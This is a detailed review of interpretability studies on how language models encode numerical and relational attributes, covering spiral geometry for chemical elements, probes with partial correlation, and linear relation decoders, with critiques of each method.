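Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was high in the early layers, fell, rose again in the middle layers and then dropped towards the output.

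The two measurements could have disagreed, because a linear map can be perfect even if it rotates every vector by 90 degrees, and the probes for the two attributes might then point in unrelated directions. A high cosine means the two probes partly share a direction, so a change in the activation that raises one prediction will tend to raise the other. The preprint's description of the middle layers as "superposition" depends on this overlap.

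To decide which cosines were meaningful, Lei and Cooper compared them with cosines between random vectors. In d dimensions, cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With about 8,000 dimensions, this is 0.011, and 99.9% of random pairs fall within ±0.036.

That range is too narrow for trained probes. The weight vector of a support vector regression is a weighted sum of its training activations, so it can only point in directions in which those activations vary. In the middle layers, the activations form one tight cluster for each of the 50 elements, and 50 points vary in at most 49 directions. For two random vectors confined to the same 49 dimensions, the 99.9% range for the cosine is about ±0.47, roughly thirteen times as wide as the published range. This is an extreme case, because the activations for two attributes need not vary in exactly the same directions,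 but it shows that probes trained on meaningless values could easily fall outside the published range.

This worry has a precedent. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined a prize-winning paper on the geometry of concepts in language models and obtained similar results from random baselines. The fair comparison here would be with probes trained on shuffled attribute values. Until someone makes that comparison, the cosine's rise and fall across layers is better evidence than its distance from the random range.

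### Rebuilding an element from a spiral

Neither measurement shows what the shared arrangement looks like or whether the model uses it, so Lei and Cooper tested both with activation patching. If the model represents the elements along a simple curve, a formula for that curve should be enough to construct a working activation for an element they had left out.

The curve they had in mind was a spiral. Chemists have long drawn the periodic table this way, with the elements in one continuous sequence and similar elements at the same angle. Lei and Cooper turned the group into an angle,

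θ = 2π · group / 18

and tried two spirals in three dimensions, with r as the atomic number. One has turns of constant width, (cos θ, sin θ, r), and the other widens like a cone, (r cos θ, r sin θ, r). Magnesium has an angle of 40 degrees, so its coordinates are (0.77, 0.64, 12) on the first spiral and (9.19, 7.71, 12) on the second.

Suppose magnesium is the element left out. The prompt is "In the periodic table, the atomic number of Mg", and the activation to replace is the one at "Mg", the last token, in layer 20 of 80. The researchers reduced the activations of the other 49 elements to 30 principal components and fitted a linear map W from these to the spiral's coordinates. They then averaged the 49 reduced activations and found the average's position on the map. Finally, they calculated the smallest change to the average that would move it to magnesium's position:

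new activation = P⁻¹( h̄ + W⁺(f − z) )

Here h̄ is the average, z is the average's position, f is magnesium's position on the spiral, W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W (which finds the smallest change), and P⁻¹ undoes the PCA. This constructed vector replaced magnesium's layer-20 activation, and the model had to produce the atomic number.

They repeated this for all 50 elements and for several other sets of coordinates. Their main measure was the share of answers within 2 of the true atomic number. The preprint also gives the answers' R² and correlation with the true values.

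| Coordinates (p = period, g = group) | Within 2 | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening spiral (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | 72% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Constant spiral (cos θ, sin θ, r) | 70% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Widening circle with period (r cos θ, r sin θ, p) | 62% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Circle with period (cos θ, sin θ, p) | 60% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Plain grid (r, g, p) | 48% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Flat spiral (r cos θ, r sin θ) | 40% | −0.14 | 0.15 |
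| Line (r) | 38% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Constant spiral, shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Line, shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Widening spiral, number prompt without elements | 48% | −0.49 | 0.72 |

The line with shuffled numbers came within 2 of the correct atomic number for 5 of the 50 elements (10%), which is no better than chance. Always answering "25" would do equally well, since it is within 2 for elements 23 to 27. The unshuffled line came within 2 for 19 elements, and the two spirals did so for 36 and 35.

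The plain grid is a useful comparison because, like the spirals, it has three coordinates and includes both atomic number and group. But it places groups 1 and 18 at opposite ends of a line, whereas on a spiral, neon (group 18) and sodium (group 1) are only 20 degrees apart. The spirals did much better than the grid (72% and 70% against 48%), which suggests that the model arranges the groups in something like a circle.

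In the other two columns, R² and correlation, the line beats every spiral. The spirals bring more answers close to the truth but also produce some large misses, which lower R² sharply. Lei and Cooper prefer the threshold of 2 because the model's vectors for number tokens are only orderly over short distances. The vector for "10", for example, is closer to the one for "40" than to the one for "21", so a miss by 30 need not be a worse failure inside the model than a miss by 11. That is a fair argument for not relying on R² alone, but the spiral does better on only one of the three measures, so the evidence for it is less decisive than the headline percentages suggest.

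Shuffling the angles lowered the constant spiral's score from 70% to 20%, below the line's score. A wrong angle evidently lowers the score, so only part of that 50-point drop reflects the benefit of the right one. The 32-point difference between the spiral and the line is a better estimate of that benefit, although the spiral also has two extra coordinates. Testing a curve such as (r, r², r³), which has as many coordinates as the spiral but no chemistry built in, would show how much the extra coordinates help by themselves.

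The circle with period is the most surprising row. Its formula doesn't include the atomic number, yet 60% of the model's answers were within 2 of the right one. Group and period together identify each of the first 50 elements, so the constructed activation may have resembled the right element's closely enough for the model to recall its atomic number as usual. The result therefore doesn't show that the model calculated the atomic number from the group and period.

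The test goes further than a probe because it shows that the model can use an activation built from the formula. But it tests only a small part of the claim about related attributes. The patch acts on the element's own token at a depth of 0.25, whereas the linear map connects activations at "is" and peaks in the middle layers. Patching also stopped working soon afterwards. In the preprint, the error levelled off by layer 20 and rose sharply after layer 30, when the model began to output words instead of numbers. Every prompt asked for the atomic number, so the experiment did not check whether the same patch would also give the right group.

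### The number prompt

The last row of the table is a control meant to show that the spiral depends on chemistry. Lei and Cooper used the prompt "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for" followed by a number from 1 to 50, and built the activations with the widening-spiral formula as if each number were an element. They call the 48% result poor and conclude that the geometry reflects the knowledge the prompt calls up, not just numerical order.

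But 48% matches the plain grid's score on real elements and exceeds the line's 38%. If 48% is a failure for the numbers, it is hard to count it as a partial success for the grid. The gap between 72% and 48% is 12 elements out of 50, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two sets of answers were independent (p ≈ 0.01). So the element prompts probably add something, but much of the spiral's success does not require any chemistry.

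The other measures support Lei and Cooper's interpretation more clearly. R² was 0.82 for the elements but −0.49 for the number prompt, which is worse than guessing the average every time. The correlation for the number prompt was 0.72, so the answers still tended to rise with the true numbers, but many were far off.

The control works as well as it does partly because the formula includes r itself, and language models have an orderly representation of plain numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that the activation for a number a follows a generalized helix. It combines a straight line in a with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

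a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Lei and Cooper point out that 18, the number of groups, is not among these periods, which supports their view that the chemical spiral is something different. But the straight-line part would help their formula on any prompt about numbers.

The comparison still needs the plain line's score on the number prompt. For elements, replacing the line with the widening spiral raised the score from 38% to 72%. If the line already scores about 48% on plain numbers, the chemical angle adds nothing there, and the spiral does depend on chemistry. If the line scores only about 15%, the angle helps plain numbers just as much as elements, and its success with elements is weak evidence about the periodic table.

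Kantamneni and Tegmark used stricter baselines for their own helix. They gave the models addition problems, replaced the activation of the first number with a fitted version, and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer. The full original activation raised it by 8.34, the nine-part helix by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect. But the helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other numerical tasks, so a shape that describes one computation well may leave out information the model uses for another.

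Later papers such as *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) cite the periodic-table spiral as an example of structured geometry. Helices also appear in representations of quantities that aren't naturally periodic. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix to the activations Llama 3.1 8B uses to track character count, and it explained 69% of the variance. If models often represent ordered quantities on a helix, the important question about the elements is whether a turn of 18 groups works better than turns of other lengths. Repeating the patching test with, say, 10 or 25 sectors instead of 18 would answer it.

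## People and places: telling one number apart from a correlated one

A probe for an element's period can score well by using the atomic number, because the two rise together. This problem is more extreme for facts about people. In Wikidata, a database of facts, the year a person was born and the year they started work have a correlation of 0.98 across about 8,100 people. A probe for the year someone started work could therefore score very well using only their birth year.

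Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, tried to tell such attributes apart in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 32B), all released in 2024. Their test data covered 402 people (birth year, death year and start of work) and 777 places (area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude). The place attributes are less closely related to each other than the years are. In the larger Wikidata samples, area and population correlate at 0.57, population and latitude at −0.29, and elevation and longitude at almost zero.

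The prompts were questions about one attribute, such as "What is the area of Texas?", and the probes read the activation at the last token. In a second condition, the prompt was only the name, "Texas".

### Partial least squares

With thousands of coordinates and about a thousand training entities per attribute, the probe has to reduce the activations to a few dimensions first. PCA would do this without regard to the attribute. Partial least squares (PLS) instead looks for directions that vary together with it. Let X hold the activations, with one row per entity, and let y hold the attribute's values, both with their averages subtracted. The first direction is

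w ∝ Xᵀy

so a coordinate gets a large weight if it tends to be high for entities with high values. PLS then removes what this direction accounts for and looks for the next one. After k rounds, it predicts y from the k coordinates it has found.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, predicted birth year from the activations of Llama 2 13B with an R² of 0.91, using only seven partial least squares (PLS) directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Two directions were enough for 80% of that score. Elevation was much harder to predict, with an R² of 0.43. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, used the same method to study questions that compare two entities, such as whether one footballer was born before another.

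PLS does not separate an attribute from others correlated with it. If people who started work in later years were also born in later years, PLS will assign a large weight to any coordinate that tracks birth year when fitting a probe for start-of-work year.

### Holding the other attribute fixed

Takagi and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities are related once a third has been taken into account. For a probe's prediction P, its own attribute A and a related attribute B, the formula is

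r(P, A | B) = (r(P, A) − r(P, B) · r(A, B)) / √((1 − r(P, B)²)(1 − r(A, B)²))

Each r is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the sizes of the gaps between values.

Suppose a start-of-work probe really reads only the birth year, and its predictions correlate with birth year at 0.90. Since the two attributes correlate at 0.98, its predictions will correlate with start of work at about 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882, which looks like success. Controlling for birth year gives

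(0.882 − 0.90 × 0.98) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.98²)) = 0

and controlling for start of work gives

(0.90 − 0.882 × 0.98) / √((1 − 0.882²)(1 − 0.98²)) ≈ 0.38

The first result corresponds to what Takagi and colleagues call fidelity, which is whether the start-of-work probe ranks people born in the same year from earliest to latest start of work. The second corresponds to contamination, which is whether the same probe ranks people who started work in the same year by when they were born.

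With attributes this closely related, both measures are sensitive to small differences. If the imaginary probe's correlation with start of work were 0.892 instead of 0.882, its fidelity would rise from 0 to 0.12.

### An asymmetry between attributes

These are the approximate levels for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Probe trained on | Related attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
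| Start of work | Birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The start-of-work probe comes close to a hypothetical probe that uses only birth year. Area and population show the same asymmetry, but more weakly, with population dominating. The other models showed similar patterns, with less contamination in Qwen2.5 32B. The start-of-work probe predicted birth year better than the probe trained on birth year did.

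Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store widely repeated facts more firmly, and that less common attributes get mixed up with the memory of related ones. That may be right, but the asymmetry could also arise because the model never learned when many of these people started work. A probe's best substitute for the missing year would then be the birth year plus twenty or so. Lei and Cooper chose the first 50 elements to avoid this problem. The recorded start years may also be less reliable than the birth years, because the start of a painter's career is often a matter of judgement. Repeating the test only with people whose starting year the model gives correctly would help to separate these explanations.

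A difference in training data may also explain why the start-of-work probe predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. Everyone in the test set has a recorded start of work, and so does everyone in the start-of-work probe's training set. The birth-year probe was trained on a separate sample of people, many of whom may have had no such record, so its training data may have resembled the test set less.

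### What the question adds

To measure contamination, Takagi and colleagues applied the start-of-work probe to activations from questions about birth year. The probe was therefore predicting an attribute that the prompt had just requested, unlike in Lei and Cooper's non-matching condition. A high contamination score could mean that birth year leaks into the representation of start of work, or that the model uses one direction for whichever year the question asks about.

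Takagi and colleagues base their claim that models exaggerate real-world correlations on cases, mainly involving area, population and latitude, in which a probe for one attribute predicted another better than the correlation in the data would suggest. But if a probe trained on area detects the size of whatever number answers the question, it could predict population almost perfectly even if the model hasn't exaggerated anything. The correlation in the data would be a fair benchmark if the area probe had to predict population from a question about area.

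The bare names avoid this difficulty, because the activation at "Texas" is the same whichever attribute the experimenter has in mind. The table gives the mean absolute correlation when a probe predicts its own attribute and when it predicts another.

| Model | Own, question | Own, bare name | Other, question | Other, bare name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
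| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Asking about an attribute in the prompt consistently improves a probe's prediction of that attribute. The effect on predictions of other attributes is smaller and less regular, and the results behind these averages vary widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Even so, between two thirds and nine tenths of the average cross-prediction remains when the prompt doesn't ask for any attribute, so most of it must come from what the model recalls from the name alone.

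### No decline with depth

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes for start of work and birth year quickly get better at predicting each other's attribute until about layer 10 of 32, a depth of 0.3, and then level off. The probes for area and population show a similar pattern. By contrast, Lei and Cooper's linear association weakens towards the output.

The two results are compatible. Takagi and colleagues always asked for the attribute they were trying to predict, so it should remain available in the late layers. As with atomic number and period, the attributes are also correlated, so one can be partly predicted even if the model keeps only the other. The correlation is even stronger here, with one year predicting 96% of the variance in the other (0.98²). A plateau for birth year and start of work is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps both.

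### Patching one number and moving another

Probing can't establish whether the model uses these directions, but Heinzerling and Inui had already tested this by patching activations in 2023 models. They added a multiple of a PLS direction to the activations around the end of the entity's name, in five neighbouring layers centred on a depth of 0.3. Llama 2 13B normally gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. As they pushed the activations further along one birth-year direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012, and pushing the other way changed it to 1882.

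They then applied the same patches while asking about other attributes. For each pair of attributes, they calculated the Spearman correlation between patch strength and the number in the model's answer, averaged over 100 entities not used to fit the directions.

| Model | Effect on the targeted attribute | Effect on other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

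In the smaller model, a patch meant to change one attribute changed the others almost as consistently as its target. The larger model separated the attributes better, but patches still had large effects on attributes they weren't meant to change.

Heinzerling and Inui point out that some side effects are reasonable. If Popper had been born in 2012, he could not have died in 1994, so it makes sense for the death year to change along with the birth year. But real-world relationships can explain only part of the side effects. In Llama 2 13B, birth-year patches moved death years with a correlation of 0.68, not far above the 0.58 average for all side effects, which includes pairs with no obvious connection. In the 7B model, the side effects averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of only 0.11, so they can't have been confined to a few naturally related pairs.

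A rank correlation also doesn't measure how far an answer moved. When Heinzerling and Inui patched the population of Zittau, a small German town, the answer went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. The correlation was 0.98, but it would have been just as high if the answer had risen by a few residents at a time. A side effect of 0.53 could therefore involve large changes or very small ones.

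None of this establishes mediated recall. The model might calculate the death year from the birth year, but it might equally produce both years from a general representation of the person's era, or of how large the answer should be, and the patch could have changed that representation instead.

### Shared facts or a general sense of size

The overlap between numerical attributes has two main explanations. One is that the model holds many facts about an entity together, and a probe for one fact picks up others that correlate with it. For example, representing Texas as a large American state gives information about both its area and its population. The other is that the model uses a generic direction, from small to large or from early to late, for many attributes.

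The bare-name results favour shared facts, since those prompts don't ask for a number that a generic direction could carry. The side effects favour a generic direction, because patching a birth year should not systematically change the model's answer for a town's population if the model keeps only related facts together. Heinzerling and Inui hypothesise that Llama 2 7B relies mostly on generic directions and that the 13B model has a mixture of generic and specific ones, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size. In the later study, Takagi and colleagues also found correlations between the attributes of people and those of places, which varied between models and were sometimes moderate in the Llama models. People and places have no facts in common that would explain these correlations, although fame might contribute if the model represents well-known people and well-known places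 similarly.

Another of their experiments also suggests a generic direction. They put up to eight solved examples before a question, such as the areas of other towns before asking for the area of Sapporo. The model's answers shifted towards the average of the examples, even after controlling for the true answer, and the shift was larger in smaller models. The PLS probe's reading at the final question mark shifted as well. In the Llama models, this influence peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The areas of other towns are not facts about Sapporo, so the probe's direction must carry something besides the entity's own attributes. But the examples and the question always concerned the same attribute, so the direction could represent size in general or only which values are typical for that attribute.

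Later work makes a single scale for all quantities unlikely. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both space numbers, durations and distances roughly logarithmically, with gaps that shrink as the values grow. But the models' representations of the same quantity in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than their representations of different quantities in the same unit.

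Cacioli also patched along the direction for number size while the model compared two numbers. At layer 5 of Llama's 32 layers, this changed the answer probabilities about four times as much as patching in random directions, but still by less than three percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, patching along the size direction had little more effect than the random patches. Clear spacing of numbers in the late layers is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it for the comparison.

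Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked newer Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If a model first converted both lengths to a common scale, the difference on that scale should predict which answer it prefers. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, this difference explained only 2% of the variance in Qwen3 4B's preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together explained 76%.

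A model may also represent numbers differently depending on their role. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Mistral 7B recovered the size of numbers almost perfectly in a controlled dataset (R² above 0.998), but much less accurately in scientific papers (0.51), where numbers serve many purposes. The paper suggests different kinds of numbers may occupy different subspaces.

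These 2026 studies concern numbers written in the prompt, and a model may handle recalled numbers differently. Overall, the evidence suggests that related attributes overlap both because they describe the same entity and because they have a partly shared representation of size. In any study of indirect recall, this shared representation could produce a linear association between two unrelated numerical attributes. But it is a poor explanation for the element maps that involve group, because group does not rise steadily with atomic number.

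### One confounder at a time

A confounder is a third variable that makes two others look more closely related than they are. Takagi and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls for only one. For places, an obvious second confounder is the kind of place. Countries tend to have larger areas and populations than villages. If a model represents whether a place is a country or a village, an area probe can use that information, and controlling for population will only partly remove its effect.

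Across the first 50 chemical elements, predictions from the earlier formula, which combines atomic number and period, correlate with group at 0.65. The correlation stays at 0.65 after controlling for atomic number and falls only to 0.62 after controlling for period. Controlling for both brings it to zero, because the formula uses only those two attributes. Controlling for one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the predictions contain separate information about group.

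*Beyond Decodability* (2026) controls for several attributes at once by running the probe in reverse. Its "encoding probe" predicts the activation from a set of known features, then measures how much worse the prediction gets when one is left out. For Texas and the other places, the features could be area, population, latitude and kind of place. If leaving out area made no difference, a successful area probe would probably have been relying on the other features.

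Statistical methods can do little to separate birth year from the year a person started work, because the two have a correlation of 0.98 and only about 4% of the variance in one is independent of the other. Separating them requires people who started work unusually early or late, or an intervention that changes the model's representation of one year without changing the other.

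## Linear maps from an entity to its attributes, and what different relations share

Lei and Cooper's map predicts the activation for one attribute of an element from the activation for another, such as magnesium's group from its atomic number. Other researchers have studied maps from an entity to one of its attributes, such as from "Mg" to "12". If two such maps start from the same entity, the two attributes can look linearly related even when the model never uses one to find the other.

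### Replacing most of the model with one formula

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single linear formula could replace everything a model does between an entity's middle-layer activation and its answer. They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated the tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B, all of which are now old models.

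In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at "Davis" in a middle layer. Let o be the final-layer activation at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, o is some complicated function F of s. Close to a known example s₀, calculus gives the approximation

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

Here J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of o changes when one coordinate of s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues calculated J for eight entities per relation and averaged the results to get a decoder:

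decoder(s) = βWs + b

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The averaged derivatives understate how much o differs between entities, and the factor β (2.25 for GPT-J) corrects for this. The relation "plays the instrument" has a single W and b, so the same formula has to give "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens.

They scored each decoder by its faithfulness, the share of new entities for which its top token matches the model's. They tested 47 relations, including facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes, and used only cases that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the decoder matched the model on most entities. Average faithfulness in GPT-J was 59% with the correction β and 43% without it. The decoder for comparative adjectives ("big" to "bigger") reached 98%. The one for company CEOs reached only 6%, although GPT-J named dozens of CEOs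 correctly.

The formula also works in reverse. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers took the final-layer activation o′ for Cat Stevens and calculated the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is a pseudo-inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W. Patching in s + Δs made the new answer the top prediction in 81% of cases on average. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the layer and the number of directions were chosen for each relation to maximize it. It also covers only the edited attribute, so other facts about the musician may have changed too.

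Since a decoder takes only s as input, it can read attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for. Hernandez and colleagues tested this on 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. The decoder for capitals, applied to the activation at the last "England", still ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases. This is good evidence for the weakest claim about indirect recall, that an attribute can be readable even when the model is about to output something else.

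### Where in the network the decoder works

For the relation between athletes and their sports, the GPT-J decoder worked well from layers 7 to 17 of 28 (a depth of 0.25 to 0.6), and then its faithfulness fell sharply. Faithfulness also peaked and then declined for many other relations. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the activation at the entity's name both describes the entity and helps predict the next word, and that prediction becomes its main role in the later layers.

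They tested this by removing the words that state the relation from the prompt. The prompt became a list such as "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis", "Lionel Messi", so that the sport came right after the name. Faithfulness then kept rising through the last layer.

This fits their explanation, but the design makes a rise very likely because, when the answer directly follows the name, s and o belong to the same token and are the same vector in the last layer. The drop in ordinary prompts, where "plays" follows "Messi", is better evidence.

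The drop also happens at a different token from Lei and Cooper's. The association they measure weakens at the last token, "is", where the model is preparing an answer about the element. Both declines could happen because information about the next word replaces earlier information, but the entity decoder experiments don't test that explanation at "is".

### One decoder for several relations

Hernandez and colleagues built a separate decoder for each relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues asked how separate these decoders are. They used GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and extended the original 47 relations to 79, adding many that overlap in meaning.

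The main test applied each of the 79 relations' decoders to the entities of all 79 relations, giving a table of 6,241 scores. If the decoder for "the country of this city" also returns the right country for a food or a landmark, it can't depend on anything specific to cities, so it extracts a broader property, something like "country of X".

The table showed blocks of relations whose decoders were largely interchangeable, including one for countries and one for antonyms. Scores were about zero between relations with nothing in common. The pattern appeared in all three models. Even among the original 47 relations, which overlap much less, several decoders scored above 0.7 on a relation they were not built for.

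In GPT-J, the decoders for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait all scored about 0.65 on one another's entities. This is weaker evidence than the country block, where there are many possible answers. Gender has only two here, so a decoder could get at least half right by always giving the more common one.

Decoders can also be interchangeable for superficial reasons. The decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "biggest" starts much like "big". Relations on the same topic did not always share a decoder. Christ and colleagues expected the relations about age to form a block, but none of their decoders worked for the others, and the gender relations split into one block for people's names and another for roles.

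If decoders overlap this much, storing them separately is wasteful. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain 47 × 4,096², or about 788 million, numbers. The researchers replaced them with a shared structure whose simplest version is

W_r = P_out (r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + … + r_kC_k) P_in

P_in projects the entity's activation into a much smaller space, and P_out projects the result back. All relations share the small matrices C₁ to C_k, and only the weights r₁ to r_k are specific to each relation. Versions with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the original method, which averaged 0.41.

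That comparison favours the compressed decoders, because they learned from the correct answers, while the original method used eight examples per relation. On new entities from the 79 relations, the compressed decoders averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the relation's most common answer. So the extreme compression is real, but much of what the small model stores may be specific to its training examples. The model produced good decoders for unseen relations only when its training set included a very similar one.

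The shared properties are the important result for indirect recall. Suppose a model represents a dish as French. A decoder for the dish's country and a decoder for the language of its name could both read that property. The two attributes would then be correlated across dishes, and an experimenter could predict one from the other, even though the model had derived neither from the other. Magnesium's group and its chemical category could be linked in the same way, through a general representation of which elements it resembles.

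Christ and colleagues' test can detect a shared property only when the answers are the same words, so it doesn't show this directly. Decoders for a country's currency and its language might both depend on recognizing France, but one returns "euro" and the other "French", so each would score zero on the other's relation. The table therefore probably misses some of the sharing that matters most for Lei and Cooper's result.

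### When a linear map exists

Edits like the one from "trumpet" to "guitar" tend to succeed more often when the entity and the answer appear together more often in the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted these co-occurrences for 25 relations and found a correlation of 0.82 with edit success in OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data. Edits worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training text for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J or 4,000 for OLMo 1B.

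A model can recall a fact without such a map. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data. The first 50 elements are therefore a favourable case for linearity, because so many texts list their attributes.

A failed decoder could also be the fault of the method. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, avoided derivatives altogether. They took the activation after a sentence alone and trained a linear probe to predict the probabilities the model gives when a prompt asks about that sentence. The probe minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

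KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

where p is the model's probability for answer y and q is the probe's. A value of 0 means that the two agree exactly.

They tested four attributes (language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness) on 8,000 to 10,000 sentences each, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They measured agreement on the top answer with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. In Llama's middle layer, F1 was 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truthfulness and 0.88 for subjectivity. Probes trained on shuffled activations stayed below 0.5. The derivative method came close to the new probe only for truthfulness.

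The probe predicted Gemma's answers well on tense (0.95) and truthfulness (0.90), worse on language (0.62), and no better than the shuffled baseline on subjectivity (0.50). Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every subjectivity question, so the probe had almost no variation to predict. Llama judged subjectivity no more accurately than always picking the more common label would. The probe still predicted its mistaken answers well, because linearity is a property of how a model produces its answers, whether or not they are true.

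Language and tense were already easy to predict in the early layers, while Llama's answers about truthfulness and subjectivity became most predictable in the middle layers. Each of these four sentence properties has between 2 and 20 possible answers, far fewer than the thousands of possible answers to a question about who a CEO is. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses more examples per relation and also finds linear readouts of entities' attributes in pretrained models. A decoder built from eight derivatives can therefore fail where another linear map would succeed.

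### Predicting success from the entity alone

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original faithfulness test on OLMo 3 7B, using the 28 relations that start from a named entity. The scores below compare OLMo 3 7B with GPT-J.

| Relation | GPT-J | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 0.92 | 0.92 |
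| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Landmark to country | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Country to currency | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Star to constellation | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Person to mother | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company to CEO | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Small differences between the columns mean little, because the two studies tuned their decoders differently and some country relations had fewer than ten test items in OLMo. But the decoders fail for parents and CEOs in both models, even though OLMo 3 came out more than four years after GPT-J.

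Rohweder and colleagues suspected that the explanation lies in what the model associates with the entity. They built an "entity lens" from derivatives like those in the original decoder, but used the neutral prompt "France is known for" instead of a question about capitals or currencies. They then checked where the lens ranked the model's answer to each real question among all tokens. A country's capital typically ranked about 7th, its currency about 31,000th, and a company's CEO about 32,000th.

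Across the 28 relations, this ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, although the lens had no information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. This suggests that a decoder works when the answer is prominent in the entity's activation before the model is asked for it.

The result can depend on how the prompt is formatted, though. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was only 0.34 with the original prompt. It rose to 0.66 when the researchers put a line break before the name, a change they made after seeing the low score. Applying the vocabulary matrix directly to the entity's activation gave a higher correlation, 0.79.

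The number of possible answers also affects how well a decoder does. A decoder for a landmark's continent has only a handful of options, so it can do well even if the answer isn't prominent. For parents and CEOs, there are hundreds of possible answers, and almost every entity has its own. Popovič and Färber likewise found that the range of possible answers helps predict how well linear probes recognize which relation a text expresses.

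Scoring only the first token of the answer is another problem. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the model's answer began with "University", which a decoder can match without identifying the university. Entity names can also be ambiguous. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools.

### From two entity maps to an attribute map

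Rohweder and colleagues also split the decoders, βWs + b, into a part that depends on the entity, βWs, and a constant, b. They then combined the constant from one relation with the entity part from another. They tested this on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, so that Canberra and Sydney could not be confused. For 24 athletes, they swapped the parts for sport and playing position. The table shows the number of correct answers.

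| Constant from | Entities | Own entity part | Other relation's entity part | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

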